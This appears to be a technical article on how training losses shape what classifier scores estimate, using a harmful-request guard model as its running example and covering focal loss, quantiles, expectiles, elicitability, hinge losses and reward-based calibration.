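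**Label smoothing** pulls every label towards one half to discourage overconfidence. With α = 0.1, ideal scores lie between 0.05 and 0.95, so label probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 become scores of 0.051 and 0.059. The order of the requests and a threshold of one half don't change, but a threshold of 0.2 should move to 0.23. A trained network may also output a score outside the ideal range, such as 0.03, which converts to a negative probability. This means the network has not minimized the loss for that request.

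**Class weighting** multiplies the loss on each harmful example by w. The expected loss becomes wη·L(q, 1) + (1 − η)·L(q, 0). Dividing by wη + 1 − η doesn't move the minimum, and the result is the ordinary expected loss for a request with label probability wη/(wη + 1 − η). The argument works for every strictly proper loss. In each case the weight multiplies the odds by w, so the developer can undo it by subtracting log w from the log-odds. (Asymmetric weights on squared error turn the mean into an expectile in a similar way.)

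Weighting the loss and lowering the threshold are two ways to account for misses being worse than false alarms. If a miss is four times as bad, the developer can train with w = 4 and block at 0.5, or train without weights and block at 0.2. An ideal model makes the same decisions either way. If she both trains with w = 4 and blocks at 0.2, she will block every request with η above about 0.06.

Developers also choose weights to balance the classes. If 1 per cent of the training requests are harmful, a weight of 99 on those requests gives the two classes equal total weight. The running example then scores 0.977. A request with η = 0.01 scores 0.5, so a score of 0.5 means that a request is as likely to be harmful as the average training request.

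With a weight that large, rounding matters. A score recorded as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to label probabilities from 0.40 to 0.67. Storing the unbounded score is safer because the correction is then only a shift of 4.6.

**Resampling** has the same effect on the expected loss as weighting. A developer can repeat each harmful example w times, or keep each harmless one with probability 1/w. Out of ten copies of the running request, keeping the seven harmless ones with probability 3/7 leaves three on average, against three harmful ones, so the best score is again 0.5. Discarding examples does leave less data to learn from. (A different share of harmful requests in deployment can call for the same kind of shift.)

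Whether a single w can correct the scores depends on how the developer selects the examples. If she selects on the label alone, the odds for every request change by the same factor. If she selects on the text of the request alone, η stays the same for each request that remains. But if she keeps all harmful examples and drops the harmless ones that an older guard model scored low, the odds rise for requests with low scores from that model and stay the same for the others, so no single shift can correct all the scores.

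The order also matters when a developer combines weighting with smoothing. If she weights each example by its original label and then smooths, weighting moves the example request's score from 0.3 to 0.5, and smoothing leaves it at 0.5. If she smooths the label first and then weights the "harmful" term of the cross-entropy, smoothing moves the score to 0.32 and weighting moves it to 0.52. To recover η, she has to undo the steps in reverse order.

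### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where background regions far outnumber objects. If p is the probability the model assigned to the label that occurred, the loss is −(1 − p)^γ log p. At γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the factor (1 − p)^γ is 0.25 for an example with p = 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with p = 0.9, so examples that the model classifies confidently and correctly contribute little.

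This also removes much of the reward for moving a correct score further from one half. To find the minimiser, let g(p) be the rate at which the loss falls as p rises:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ/p − γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

At the best score, the pull from the harmful labels equals the pull from the harmless ones:

η·g(q) = (1 − η)·g(1 − q).

For η = 0.3 and γ = 2, both sides equal 0.54 when q is about 0.42. Solving the equation for q requires numerical methods, but solving it for η gives the formula in the table. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, derived this formula for any number of classes. They proved that focal loss is classification-calibrated for every γ but strictly proper only at γ = 0, and that applying the formula never changes which class has the highest score.

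With two classes, the ideal score is closer to one half than η is, except when η is 0, one half or 1. At η = 0.3, an exponent γ of 1 gives a score of 0.38, and an exponent of 5 gives 0.46. The distortion is more serious for rare harms. At γ = 2, a request with η = 0.01 scores 0.15, and blocking raw scores above 0.2 blocks every request with η above about 0.024. With many classes, the ideal score can instead be overconfident, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues found with as few as five classes when γ was very small.

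They also argue that temperature scaling is no substitute for the map. Temperature scaling divides all the unbounded scores by one constant, which the developer fits on held-out data. In a simulation with three classes and known label probabilities, the scores were still far from the true probabilities after temperature scaling, but the map brought them very close.

The objection is much weaker for a yes-or-no guard model. At γ = 2, the true log-odds are 2.68 times the log-odds of the raw score at η = 0.3, 2.69 times at η = 0.01, and still only about 2.8 times at η = one in a million. Multiplying the raw score's log-odds by a single constant therefore comes close to the exact map over the range most developers care about.

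The exact map can worsen the calibration of a real network's scores. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained image classifiers of several sizes on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of objects and animals. On the house numbers, the map greatly reduced the expected calibration error. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels, it increased the error because the networks had fitted their training labels too confidently and so had not reached the minimiser that the map assumes. With label smoothing of 0.1, which counteracts overconfidence, the error of the raw scores rose steeply with γ, and the map removed most of that rise.

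Focal loss pulls scores towards one half, which can offset a network's overconfidence. This explains why other researchers had found it good for calibration even though it isn't proper. On CIFAR-10, the exponent that gave the lowest calibration error without the map was 0 for the smallest network and 2 for the largest, and it rose to 3 when the largest network was trained on only a tenth of the data. On most of 30 other datasets, plain cross-entropy did better than focal loss, and applying the map brought focal loss to about the same level.

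## Quantiles, expectiles and statistics no loss can target

Squared error and absolute error penalise an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. A developer of a guard model may think underestimating a request's severity is worse than overestimating it, and can weight underestimates more heavily in the loss. With this weighting, absolute error makes the score estimate a quantile, and squared error makes it estimate an expectile.

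### Quantiles from weighted absolute error

For a chosen τ between 0 and 1, the pinball loss multiplies the absolute error by τ when the score s is below the rating y and by 1 − τ when it is above. At τ = 0.85, each point of underestimate adds 0.85 to the loss and each point of overestimate adds 0.15. At τ = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

Let F(s) be the share of ratings at or below s. A small increase in s costs 1 − τ for each rating below the score and saves τ for each rating above it, so the slope of the expected loss is

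(1 − τ)F(s) − τ(1 − F(s)) = F(s) − τ.

As the score rises, the expected loss falls until at least a share τ of the ratings lies at or below the score, so the τ-quantile minimises the loss. On the ten ratings with τ = 0.85, the slope is 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05 between 3 and 5, and 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 between 5 and 8. The best score is therefore 5, with an expected loss of 0.75, compared with 0.85 at 3 and 0.90 at 8. At τ = 0.9, the slope between 5 and 8 would be zero, and every score in that range would be a 0.9-quantile.

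*Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended this minimisation from a single sample to linear models, where the quantile can vary with the input. Neural networks can use the same loss.

### Expectiles from weighted squared error

Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, applied the same idea to squared error. Their loss is τ(y − s)² when the score is below the rating and (1 − τ)(s − y)² when it is above. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

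τ · (average excess above s) = (1 − τ) · (average shortfall below s),

where a rating below s has an excess of zero and a rating above s has a shortfall of zero. The score that solves this equation is the τ-expectile.

For the ten ratings with τ = 0.85, suppose the score s lies between 3 and 5. The two ratings above it sum to 13 and the eight below it sum to 7, so 0.85(13 − 2s) = 0.15(8s − 7), which gives s = 12.1/2.9, or about 4.17. This is a weighted mean of the ratings, with a weight of 0.85 on each rating above the score and 0.15 on each rating below it.

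If the last reviewer had written 80 instead of 8, the quantile would still be 5, but the expectile would rise to 31.7. This is because the slope of the pinball loss depends only on how many ratings are on each side of the score, while the slope of the weighted squared error also depends on how far they are from it. Ignoring the distance helps if the 80 is a typing error, but does harm if the reviewer who wrote it was the only one to notice what the request was for.

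Expectiles are harder than quantiles to explain to someone who has to act on them. By definition, about 85 per cent of ratings lie at or below the 0.85-quantile, but no fixed share lies below the 0.85-expectile. The share is 80 per cent for these ratings and 70 per cent for the earlier symmetric set (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4), whose 0.85-expectile is 2.78. However, Powell and Newey note that expectile estimators are much simpler to calculate than quantile estimators.

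As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the largest value in the distribution. At τ = 0.99 it is 7.44 for the ten ratings. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine used this in 2021 to train agents from a fixed record of past behaviour. They needed to estimate the value of the best action in each situation, but taking the maximum over all possible actions would have relied on estimates for actions not in the record, so they fitted a high expectile over the recorded actions. A separate model, trained with squared error, averaged over chance outcomes so that one lucky outcome didn't make a poor action look good. The method was competitive with earlier ones on simulated walking robots and clearly better in difficult mazes.

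### The same losses on a yes-or-no label

With labels of 0 and 1, the expected pinball loss is ητ(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 − τ)s for scores between 0 and 1. Its slope is 1 − τ − η, which doesn't depend on s. The best score is therefore 0 when η is below 1 − τ and 1 when η is above it. At τ = 0.85, the best score switches from 0 to 1 at η = 0.15, so the request with η = 0.3 gets a score of 1.

With this loss, the classifier learns a decision rule. The loss is 0.15 for a score of 1 on a harmless request and 0.85 for a score of 0 on a harmful one. These are the penalties for false alarms and misses that give a blocking threshold of 0.15. As with absolute error, the ideal score shows only whether η is above or below the threshold, so a developer couldn't move the threshold later without retraining.

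Weighted squared error keeps the probability. Its expected loss is ητ(1 − s)² + (1 − η)(1 − τ)s², and the slope is zero when

s/(1 − s) = τ/(1 − τ) · η/(1 − η).

The loss multiplies the odds by τ/(1 − τ), just as a class weight of that size would. At τ = 0.85 the factor is 17/3, so for η = 0.3 the odds rise from 3/7 to 17/7 and the score is 0.708. Dividing the score's odds by 17/3 recovers the odds of η, and hence η itself.

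| η | Best score under pinball loss, τ = 0.85 | Best score under weighted squared error, τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.386 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.586 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.850 |

The pinball loss is more useful if the model trains on the severity ratings. The 0.85-quantile of severity reaches the cut-off of 3 exactly when more than 15 per cent of reviewers rate the request 3 or higher, so comparing the quantile with 3 gives the same decision as the yes-or-no model. The developer can also raise the cut-off to 6 without retraining. The request's quantile of 5 is then below the cut-off, which is correct because only one reviewer in ten rated it 6 or higher. Training on severity leaves the developer free to change the cut-off but fixes the probability threshold, while training on yes-or-no labels does the reverse. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting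 and colleagues, 2015) states this correspondence as an identity between the two kinds of loss.

### All the losses for one statistic

Squared error is one of many losses that are consistent for the mean, and the pinball loss and weighted squared error also belong to larger families. To find each family, one starts from a quantity whose average is zero exactly when the score equals the statistic. For the mean, this quantity is s − y. For any smooth consistent loss and any distribution on two ratings, the slope of the loss and s − y must average to zero at the same score. This holds for every pair of ratings, so the ratio of the slope to s − y can't depend on the rating. The slope is therefore h(s)(s − y) for some non-negative function h, and integrating it gives the loss. Gneiting calls this method Osband's principle and uses it to derive the following families under mild smoothness conditions.

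| Statistic | Averages to zero at the statistic | Consistent losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | s − y | φ(y) − φ(s) − φ′(s)(y − s), with φ convex |
| τ-quantile | 1 − τ if y ≤ s, −τ if y > s | The quantity on the left times g(s) − g(y), with g non-decreasing |
| τ-expectile | (1 − τ)(s − y) if y ≤ s, τ(s − y) if y > s | A loss for the mean, times 1 − τ if y ≤ s or τ if y > s |

The losses for the mean are the Bregman divergences from Savage's construction, applied to any numerical label. The quantile losses, which Gneiting calls generalised piecewise linear, are pinball losses on a rescaled axis. A loss built from φ is strictly consistent if φ is strictly convex, and one built from g is strictly consistent if g is strictly increasing, as long as the expectations are finite.

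Savage showed that squared error is the only Bregman divergence, up to a constant factor, that depends on the error alone. The others treat errors differently depending on where they occur. For example, taking φ(y) = y log y gives the loss y log(y/s) − y + s, which equals s when the rating is 0. On the ten ratings, both this loss and squared error are minimised at 2. If one model scores the request 1 and another scores it 3, squared error puts both 1.0 above the minimum, but the logarithmic loss puts the first 0.39 above its minimum and the second 0.19 above.

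Ehm and colleagues explain such differences by writing every consistent loss as a weighted average of elementary losses, one for each threshold θ. For the mean, the elementary loss is |y − θ| if θ lies between the score and the rating, and zero otherwise. They interpret it as the loss from a bad investment decision, where θ is the price and y the eventual revenue. A score of 1 leads to wrong decisions at prices between 1 and 2, and a score of 3 does so at prices between 2 and 3. Squared error weights all prices equally, while the logarithmic loss weights them by 1/θ and so penalises the low score more. For yes-or-no labels, these become the weights over decision thresholds that distinguish the Brier loss from cross-entropy.

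This also gives a way to compare two models without choosing a loss. If one model has the lower average elementary loss at every θ, it has the lower average loss under every consistent loss. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each model's average elementary loss against θ. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

### Transforming or weighting the ratings

Severity ratings are often skewed, and a common remedy is to train on log(1 + y) instead of y. With squared error, the model then estimates the mean of log(1 + y). Undoing the logarithm gives

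exp(mean of log(1 + y)) − 1,

which is 1.19 on the ten ratings, not 2. No formula gets from 1.19 back to the mean without further knowledge of the distribution's shape. The new statistic is also much less sensitive to the top rating. If the last reviewer had written 80, it would rise only to 1.73.

In *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) work out the statistic for many such transformations. Squared error on yᵃ makes the scores estimate the a-th root of the mean of yᵃ. For the ten ratings, this is 1.04 when a = ½, 2 when a = 1 and 3.22 when a = 2. Hydrologists had already found that raising the exponent improved their predictions of high river flows. Tyralis and Papacharalampous attribute part of this improvement to the statistic increasing with a.

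They also predicted the prices of 8,798 houses in Melbourne from their floor areas, training on half and testing on the other half. Models trained with a larger exponent a predicted higher prices, and each model scored best on the loss it was trained on. The model with a = 1 had a squared error of 0.333, against 0.336 for a = ½ and 0.356 for a = 2. On the loss for a = 2, the model trained on it scored 7.08, and the other two scored 7.75 and 7.81. A developer who trains on log severity and reports squared error on raw severity is likewise evaluating a model on a different loss from the one it was trained on.

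An increasing transformation of the label transforms its quantiles in the same way, so they can be converted back. For example, the 0.85-quantile of log(1 + y) is log 6, which converts back to 5. A decreasing transformation turns the τ-quantile into the (1 − τ)-quantile. Yes-or-no labels also allow recovery, because the probability of a yes, η, determines their whole distribution. Squared error on log(1 + y) gives a converted score of 2^η − 1, or 0.231 for the running request, and solving that formula for η recovers the probability.

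Weighting examples by their severity also changes the statistic. Gneiting proves that if the weight w(y) depends only on the label, the model estimates the same statistic of a different distribution, in which each label's probability is proportional to w(y) times its original probability. Suppose a developer weights squared error by the rating so that severe requests count more in training. Ratings of 0 then have no effect, and the best score becomes the mean square divided by the mean, 10.4/2 = 5.2. The developer may have wanted a better estimate of the mean for severe requests, but the model now overestimates the mean wherever reviewers disagree.

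### The Huber loss

The Huber loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error. It is half the squared error for errors up to some size a, and a·|error| − a²/2 for larger ones. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, explains why the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for temperature forecasts. The bureau preferred five errors of 1 °C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C. But it thought an error of 9 °C was hardly worse for its reputation than one of 8 °C, so it preferred errors of 9 °C and 0 °C to errors of 8 °C and 4 °C.

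| Errors (°C) | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Mean Huber loss, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 9, 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 11.25 |
| 8, 4 | 6 | 40 | 13.5 |

Absolute error contradicts the bureau's first preference and squared error contradicts its second, while the Huber loss agrees with both.

The slope of the Huber loss is the error, cut off at −a and a. For the ten ratings with a = 3, the best score is 1.625, where the cut-off errors average to zero. This score is between the median of 1 and the mean of 2. Replacing the 8 with 80 doesn't change the best score, because that rating's error is already cut off. For the original ratings, the best score is the median when a = 1 and the mean when a is 6 or more. Taggart shows that weighting positive and negative errors differently similarly produces a statistic between the quantile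 and the expectile. For yes-or-no labels with a of at least 1, no error exceeds a, so the Huber loss is half the Brier loss.

### Statistics that no single score can learn

Some statistics have no consistent loss, or only useless ones such as a constant. Many of them fail a simple test. If two label distributions have the same value t of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of the two must also have the value t. This is because the expected loss of any score under the mixture is the corresponding mixture of its expected losses under the two distributions, so a t that minimises both also minimises the mixture. A statistic with this property is said to have convex level sets. Mixtures are common in practice, because when a model can't tell two kinds of request apart, the labels it trains on for them are a mixture.

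The variance fails this test. A yes-or-no label with η = 0.3 has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and so does one with η = 0.7. An equal mixture of the two has η = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the variance were the only minimiser of some loss, the best score for the mixture would have to be both 0.21 and 0.25.

Conditional value-at-risk, also known as expected shortfall, also fails this test. It is the average of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 15 per cent of the ten ratings it is 7, because that share contains the 8 and half of the 5. An example using the worst half shows why it fails. If every reviewer rates one request 4, its worst half averages 4. If three quarters of reviewers rate another request 0 and a quarter rate it 8, its worst half is an even split of 8s and 0s, which also averages 4. In an equal mixture of the two, one eighth of all the ratings are 8s and 4s fill the rest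 of the worst half, so its average is 5.

Gneiting proved this failure for general classes of distributions and suggested that it might explain why few researchers had compared forecasts of conditional value-at-risk, despite its popularity in finance. For the same reason, no single-output loss will train a guard model to output the average severity according to the most worried 15 per cent of reviewers.

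### Adding a second output

A model that estimates η for a yes-or-no label also determines the label's variance, η(1 − η). For severity ratings, the variance follows from the mean and the mean square, and a model can estimate each with its own squared-error loss. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) treats this pair as a standard case where the joint loss is the sum of one loss for each statistic.

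Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, ask how many outputs a statistic needs rather than whether it is elicitable. Without restrictions, one output could in principle be enough, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and can encode an entire distribution. They rule this out by allowing only outputs whose correct value makes some quantity average to zero, as in Osband's principle. Under that restriction, the variance needs exactly two outputs.

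For conditional value-at-risk, the extra output is the quantile at which the tail begins. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the two are jointly elicitable under mild conditions, even though one of them isn't elicitable alone. To see how this works, let v be the model's quantile, let e be its tail average, and define

z = v + max(0, y − v)/(1 − τ).

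For a fixed v, the average of z is never below the true tail average, and it equals the tail average when v is the τ-quantile. On the ten ratings with τ = 0.85, it is 7 at v = 5, 7.67 at v = 3 and 8 at v = 8. One joint loss for positive e is

log e + z/e.

For any e, this is smallest when the average of z is smallest, which happens when v is the quantile. The remaining expression, log e + 7/e, has slope (e − 7)/e², so its minimum is at e = 7.

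Replacing z with (y − m)² gives a joint loss for the mean m and the variance e, because the average of (y − m)² is smallest at the mean and equals the variance there. Apart from constants, this is the loss for fitting a normal distribution by maximum likelihood. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) identifies both variance and conditional value-at-risk as the smallest expected loss, up to scale, in estimating a different statistic that is elicitable.

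The same thesis points out that joint losses are limited to comparing joint estimates. Suppose one model outputs the correct quantile, 5, and an incorrect tail average, 6, while another outputs an incorrect quantile, 3, and the correct tail average, 7. Under the joint loss above, the first model has the lower expected loss (2.96 versus 3.04) because its quantile is correct, even though its tail average is wrong.

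Fissler, Merz and Wüthrich (2021), in *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression*, trained neural networks to output a quantile together with the averages below and above it. The network's design keeps these three outputs in the right order. They trained all three at once with a single joint loss, which avoids the problems of fitting the quantile first when the outputs share parameters. They report that this approach did better than classical methods on accident insurance claims.

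A model can also estimate many quantiles to approximate the whole distribution, then use that to compute any statistic. Dorka did this in 2024 for reward models, which score a language model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. Most reward models output a single number, but Dorka's used quantile regression to estimate a distribution of rewards for each response. It did better than comparable single-number models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Dorka also used the distributions to train a language model to avoid risk, and it produced fewer extremely bad responses.

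### The mode of a continuous scale

When ratings are whole numbers, a loss of 1 for any miss elicits the mode. If reviewers can rate severity anywhere on a continuous scale, an exact match has probability zero, so every score has an expected loss of 1.

A loss can approximate the mode by penalising only misses larger than some distance c. The best score is then the midpoint of the modal interval, the interval of length 2c that contains the most probability. For well-behaved distributions, this midpoint approaches the mode as c shrinks, but each value of c defines a different loss. Gneiting left open whether a single loss could elicit the mode, and Heinrich proved in 2014 that none can.

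The mode passes the test of convex level sets, but no loss can target it, because it depends on the height of the density, whereas the expected loss depends on how much probability lies in each region. Suppose severities follow a bell curve around 2 with a peak density of 0.4. Now move one thousandth of the probability into an interval of width 0.0001 around 7. The density there is about 10, so the mode jumps from 2 to 7. But the expected loss of each score changes by at most about a thousandth of the losses involved, and a lighter, narrower spike can make that change arbitrarily small. So if 2 had a strictly lower expected loss than 7 before the move, it still does when the spike is light enough, even though the mode is now 7.

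A second output doesn't help with the mode. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves that the mode can't be computed from a short list of statistics of the kind Frongillo and Kash allow. The same is true of the modal interval, even though it has a consistent loss of its own.

Developers who want a range of plausible severities instead of one number face similar difficulties. For 70 per cent coverage, the equal-tailed interval runs from the 0.15-quantile to the 0.85-quantile, here from 0 to 5. The shortest interval that contains at least 70 per cent of the ratings runs only from 0 to 2. Brehmer and Gneiting's *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) proves that the shortest interval isn't elicitable for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable, because two pinball losses elicit its ends. Its usual loss, the Winkler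 score, adds the interval's width to a penalty for each rating outside it. At 70 per cent coverage the penalty is 6.67 times the distance to the nearer end, so on the ten ratings the interval from 0 to 5 scores 7.0 and the one from 0 to 2 scores 8.7.

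## Losses with kinks, flat stretches or steps

A kink is a point where the slope of a loss jumps. The pinball loss has one where the score equals the rating, and scores trained on it still estimate a quantile. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) for a margin m, also has a kink, but its ideal scores show only which label is more likely. The count of wrong decisions has a step with flat stretches on either side, so gradient descent can't use it. None of these losses is differentiable everywhere, but the statistic each one targets depends much more on whether requests with different label probabilities have different best scores.

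### Why hinge-loss scores aren't probabilities

For a score v between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

η(1 − v) + (1 − η)(1 + v) = 1 + (1 − 2η)v.

This is a straight line in v. For the running request, with η = 0.3, its slope is 0.4, so lowering the score reduces the expected loss. Below −1, harmless labels add no loss, and the expected loss becomes η(1 − v), with a slope of −0.3. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the kink, v = −1.

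The slope is −η just to the left of −1 and 1 − 2η just to the right. For every η between 0 and one half, the first is negative and the second is positive, so the best score stays at −1. By the same argument, it is +1 for every η between one half and 1.

A support vector machine is a classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. In practice it outputs many different scores, because the penalty and the limits of the model keep it from reaching the minimiser. Developers often fit a sigmoid to these scores on held-out data, a method John Platt proposed in 1999. This can produce calibrated probabilities, but it can't restore differences that training has removed. If a support vector machine that reached the minimiser gave a score of −1 to two equally common requests, one with η = 0.1 and the other with η = 0.3, the fitted sigmoid would return their average, 0.2, for both.

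### Probabilities or a sparse model

The kink can also make predictions faster. When training finishes, the examples that pull a score up balance those that pull it down. Under the hinge loss, an example with a margin above 1 has no pull, so removing it from the training set would not change the model. Many support vector machines make predictions by comparing a new input with the remaining examples, so they run faster when fewer remain.

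If ten copies of the running request are all scored −1 under the hinge loss, the three harmful copies have a margin of −1, and each pulls the score up with a strength of 1. The seven harmless copies are exactly at the kink, where each can pull the score down with any strength from 0 to 1. Three of them at full strength balance the harmful copies, so the other four need not pull at all. Under the logistic loss, every example pulls at every finite score. Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari showed in 2007 that, more generally, sparseness (some examples having no pull) doesn't occur when the scores determine the label probabilities unambiguously.

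A mixed loss can have each property over part of the range of η. If a developer adds half the squared hinge loss to the hinge loss, the best score is 4η − 2 for η between 0.25 and 0.75. In that range, the developer can recover η from the score, and all ten copies of the running request affect it. Below 0.25, the best score stays at −1. For a request with η = 0.1, removing six of the nine harmless copies would leave the best score unchanged.

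Smoothing away the kink does not necessarily make it practical to recover η from the score. Suppose a developer replaces the corner of the hinge loss with a short curve between margins of 0.9 and 1, making the loss differentiable everywhere. For η below one half, the best score is then −1 + 0.1·η/(1 − η). Each η in this range has a different best score, but all these scores lie between −1 and −0.9. An error of 0.05 in the score is larger than the difference between the best scores for η = 0.01 and η = 0.3.

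| η | Hinge | Hinge with a rounded corner | Hinge plus half the squared hinge | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1 | −0.999 | −1 | −0.98 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.989 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | −1 | −0.957 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.45 | −1 | −0.918 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

### Losses made of straight pieces

The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces. As with the hinge loss, minimizing any convex margin loss with a finite number of straight pieces gives scores that don't determine the probability η. The expected loss also consists of straight pieces, with kinks at the same scores for every η, and if it has a minimum, it has one at a kink. There are only finitely many kinks, so they can't represent every η between 0 and 1.

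They can still represent a decision, even one with more than two options. For example, suppose a margin loss equals 1 at a margin of zero and has a slope of −4 for negative margins, −1 for margins between 0 and 1, and 0 beyond that. Its best score is −1 when η is below 0.2, 0 when η is between 0.2 and 0.8, and +1 when η is above 0.8. A developer can read these scores as "allow", "refer to a human" and "block". They are the right decisions if the penalty for a referral is a fifth of the penalty for a wrong verdict. For the running request, the expected penalty is 0.3 for allowing, 0.7 for blocking and 0.2 for referring, which agrees with the best score of 0.

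Under the general condition in Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner's *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021), a loss indirectly elicits a statistic if some link converts each best score into a value of the statistic that is correct for every label distribution with that best score. The hinge loss indirectly elicits the more likely label but not η.

They prove that minimising a surrogate can't reliably lead to a statistic that the surrogate doesn't indirectly elicit. If two distributions share a best score but need different answers, a model that outputs this score has the smallest possible expected loss on both, yet the converted score is wrong for at least one of them. In a 2019 paper, the same three researchers showed that every convex piecewise-linear surrogate corresponds to a choice among finitely many options, and that every such choice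 has a matching surrogate of this kind, though the surrogate may need several outputs.

### Kinks and steps that keep the probability

A strictly proper loss can have a kink too. The slope of its expected loss is (q − η)·ω(q), where ω(q) is the weight on the decision threshold q. If this weight is 2 for thresholds below 0.5 and 4 for thresholds above it, the loss has a kink at q = 0.5. For the running request, where η = 0.3, the slope jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 at the kink. The minimum is still at q = η, the only point where the slope changes sign. The best score stays at a kink over a range of η only if the slopes on either side of the kink have opposite signs throughout that range, as they do for the hinge loss.

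A step in the loss does not always change the best score. The convex curve in Savage's construction may have a kink, as long as it has no straight stretches. If the Brier loss's curve is given a kink at 0.2, where its slope jumps by 1, the loss gains a step. The step adds 0.2 to the loss for a harmless request scored above 0.2, and 0.8 for a harmful one scored below 0.2. At η = 0.3, this adds 0.24 to the expected loss for scores below 0.2 and 0.14 for scores above it, so the best score is still 0.3.

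This addition would not affect gradient descent, however. The extra loss is constant on each side of 0.2, so the slope is the same as the Brier loss's at every score except 0.2. The step can change how an evaluator ranks two finished models, but it won't focus training on the threshold.

### Rewards for right answers

Reinforcement learning can optimise a count of errors even though the count has no useful gradient. The model samples an answer and receives a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. Suppose a guard model answers "harmful" with probability π and gets a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is 1 minus the expected absolute error of π, or (1 − η) + (2η − 1)π. For the running request this is 0.7 − 0.4π, a straight line that is highest at π = 0. A developer who reads π as the probability of harm would conclude that the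 request is certainly harmless.

If a sigmoid produces π from an unbounded score, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that score is (2η − 1)π(1 − π). When η < 1/2, this slope gets closer to zero as π approaches 0 but never reaches it, so longer training keeps pushing the score down. Under cross-entropy, the corresponding slope is zero when π = η, so the score can settle there.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. It is usually β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, which answers "harmful" with probability π₀. Setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero gives

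logit π = logit π₀ + (2η − 1)/β,

where logit means the log-odds. With π₀ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the log-odds for the running request fall from −0.85 to −4.85, and π falls to 0.008. The next table assumes that the starting model's probabilities were exactly right, so that π₀ = η.

| η | No penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.00004 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.008 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.231 |
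| 0.6 | 1 | 0.647 | 0.917 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.99996 |

With a penalty, different label probabilities still have different best scores, so someone who knows β could in principle recover the label probability η from the score. At β = 0.1, doing so requires very precise scores, and it works only if the starting model was right and training reached the optimum.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

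Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the right-or-wrong reward but have the model also state a confidence q that its answer is correct. From the reward for the answer they subtract the Brier loss of q. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For a given answer, the best confidence is q = p, which gives an average reward of p². This reward grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. For the running request, "harmless" with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, and "harmful" with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09. The best policy still always answers "harmless", but a developer can now calculate η from the confidence, as 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

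The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier term alone, a model could deliberately answer an open-ended question wrongly, state a confidence of 0 and avoid any loss. Damani and colleagues also show that log loss can't simply replace the Brier loss here. With log loss, an answer that is correct half the time gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is better, because its reward is 0. This problem disappears on a yes-or-no label, because the two answers' probabilities of being correct add up to 1, so their expected log losses are equal.

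The language model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One or both of the relevant paragraphs had been removed from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. Neither version of the training included a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
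|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with confidences from a second model trained by cross-entropy | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong 37 per cent of the time, and its ECE and average Brier loss were both 0.37. A model with the same error rate that claimed complete certainty about every answer would get the same figures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this model, because its training didn't reward it for stating a sensible confidence. On mathematics problems, the Brier term reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy.

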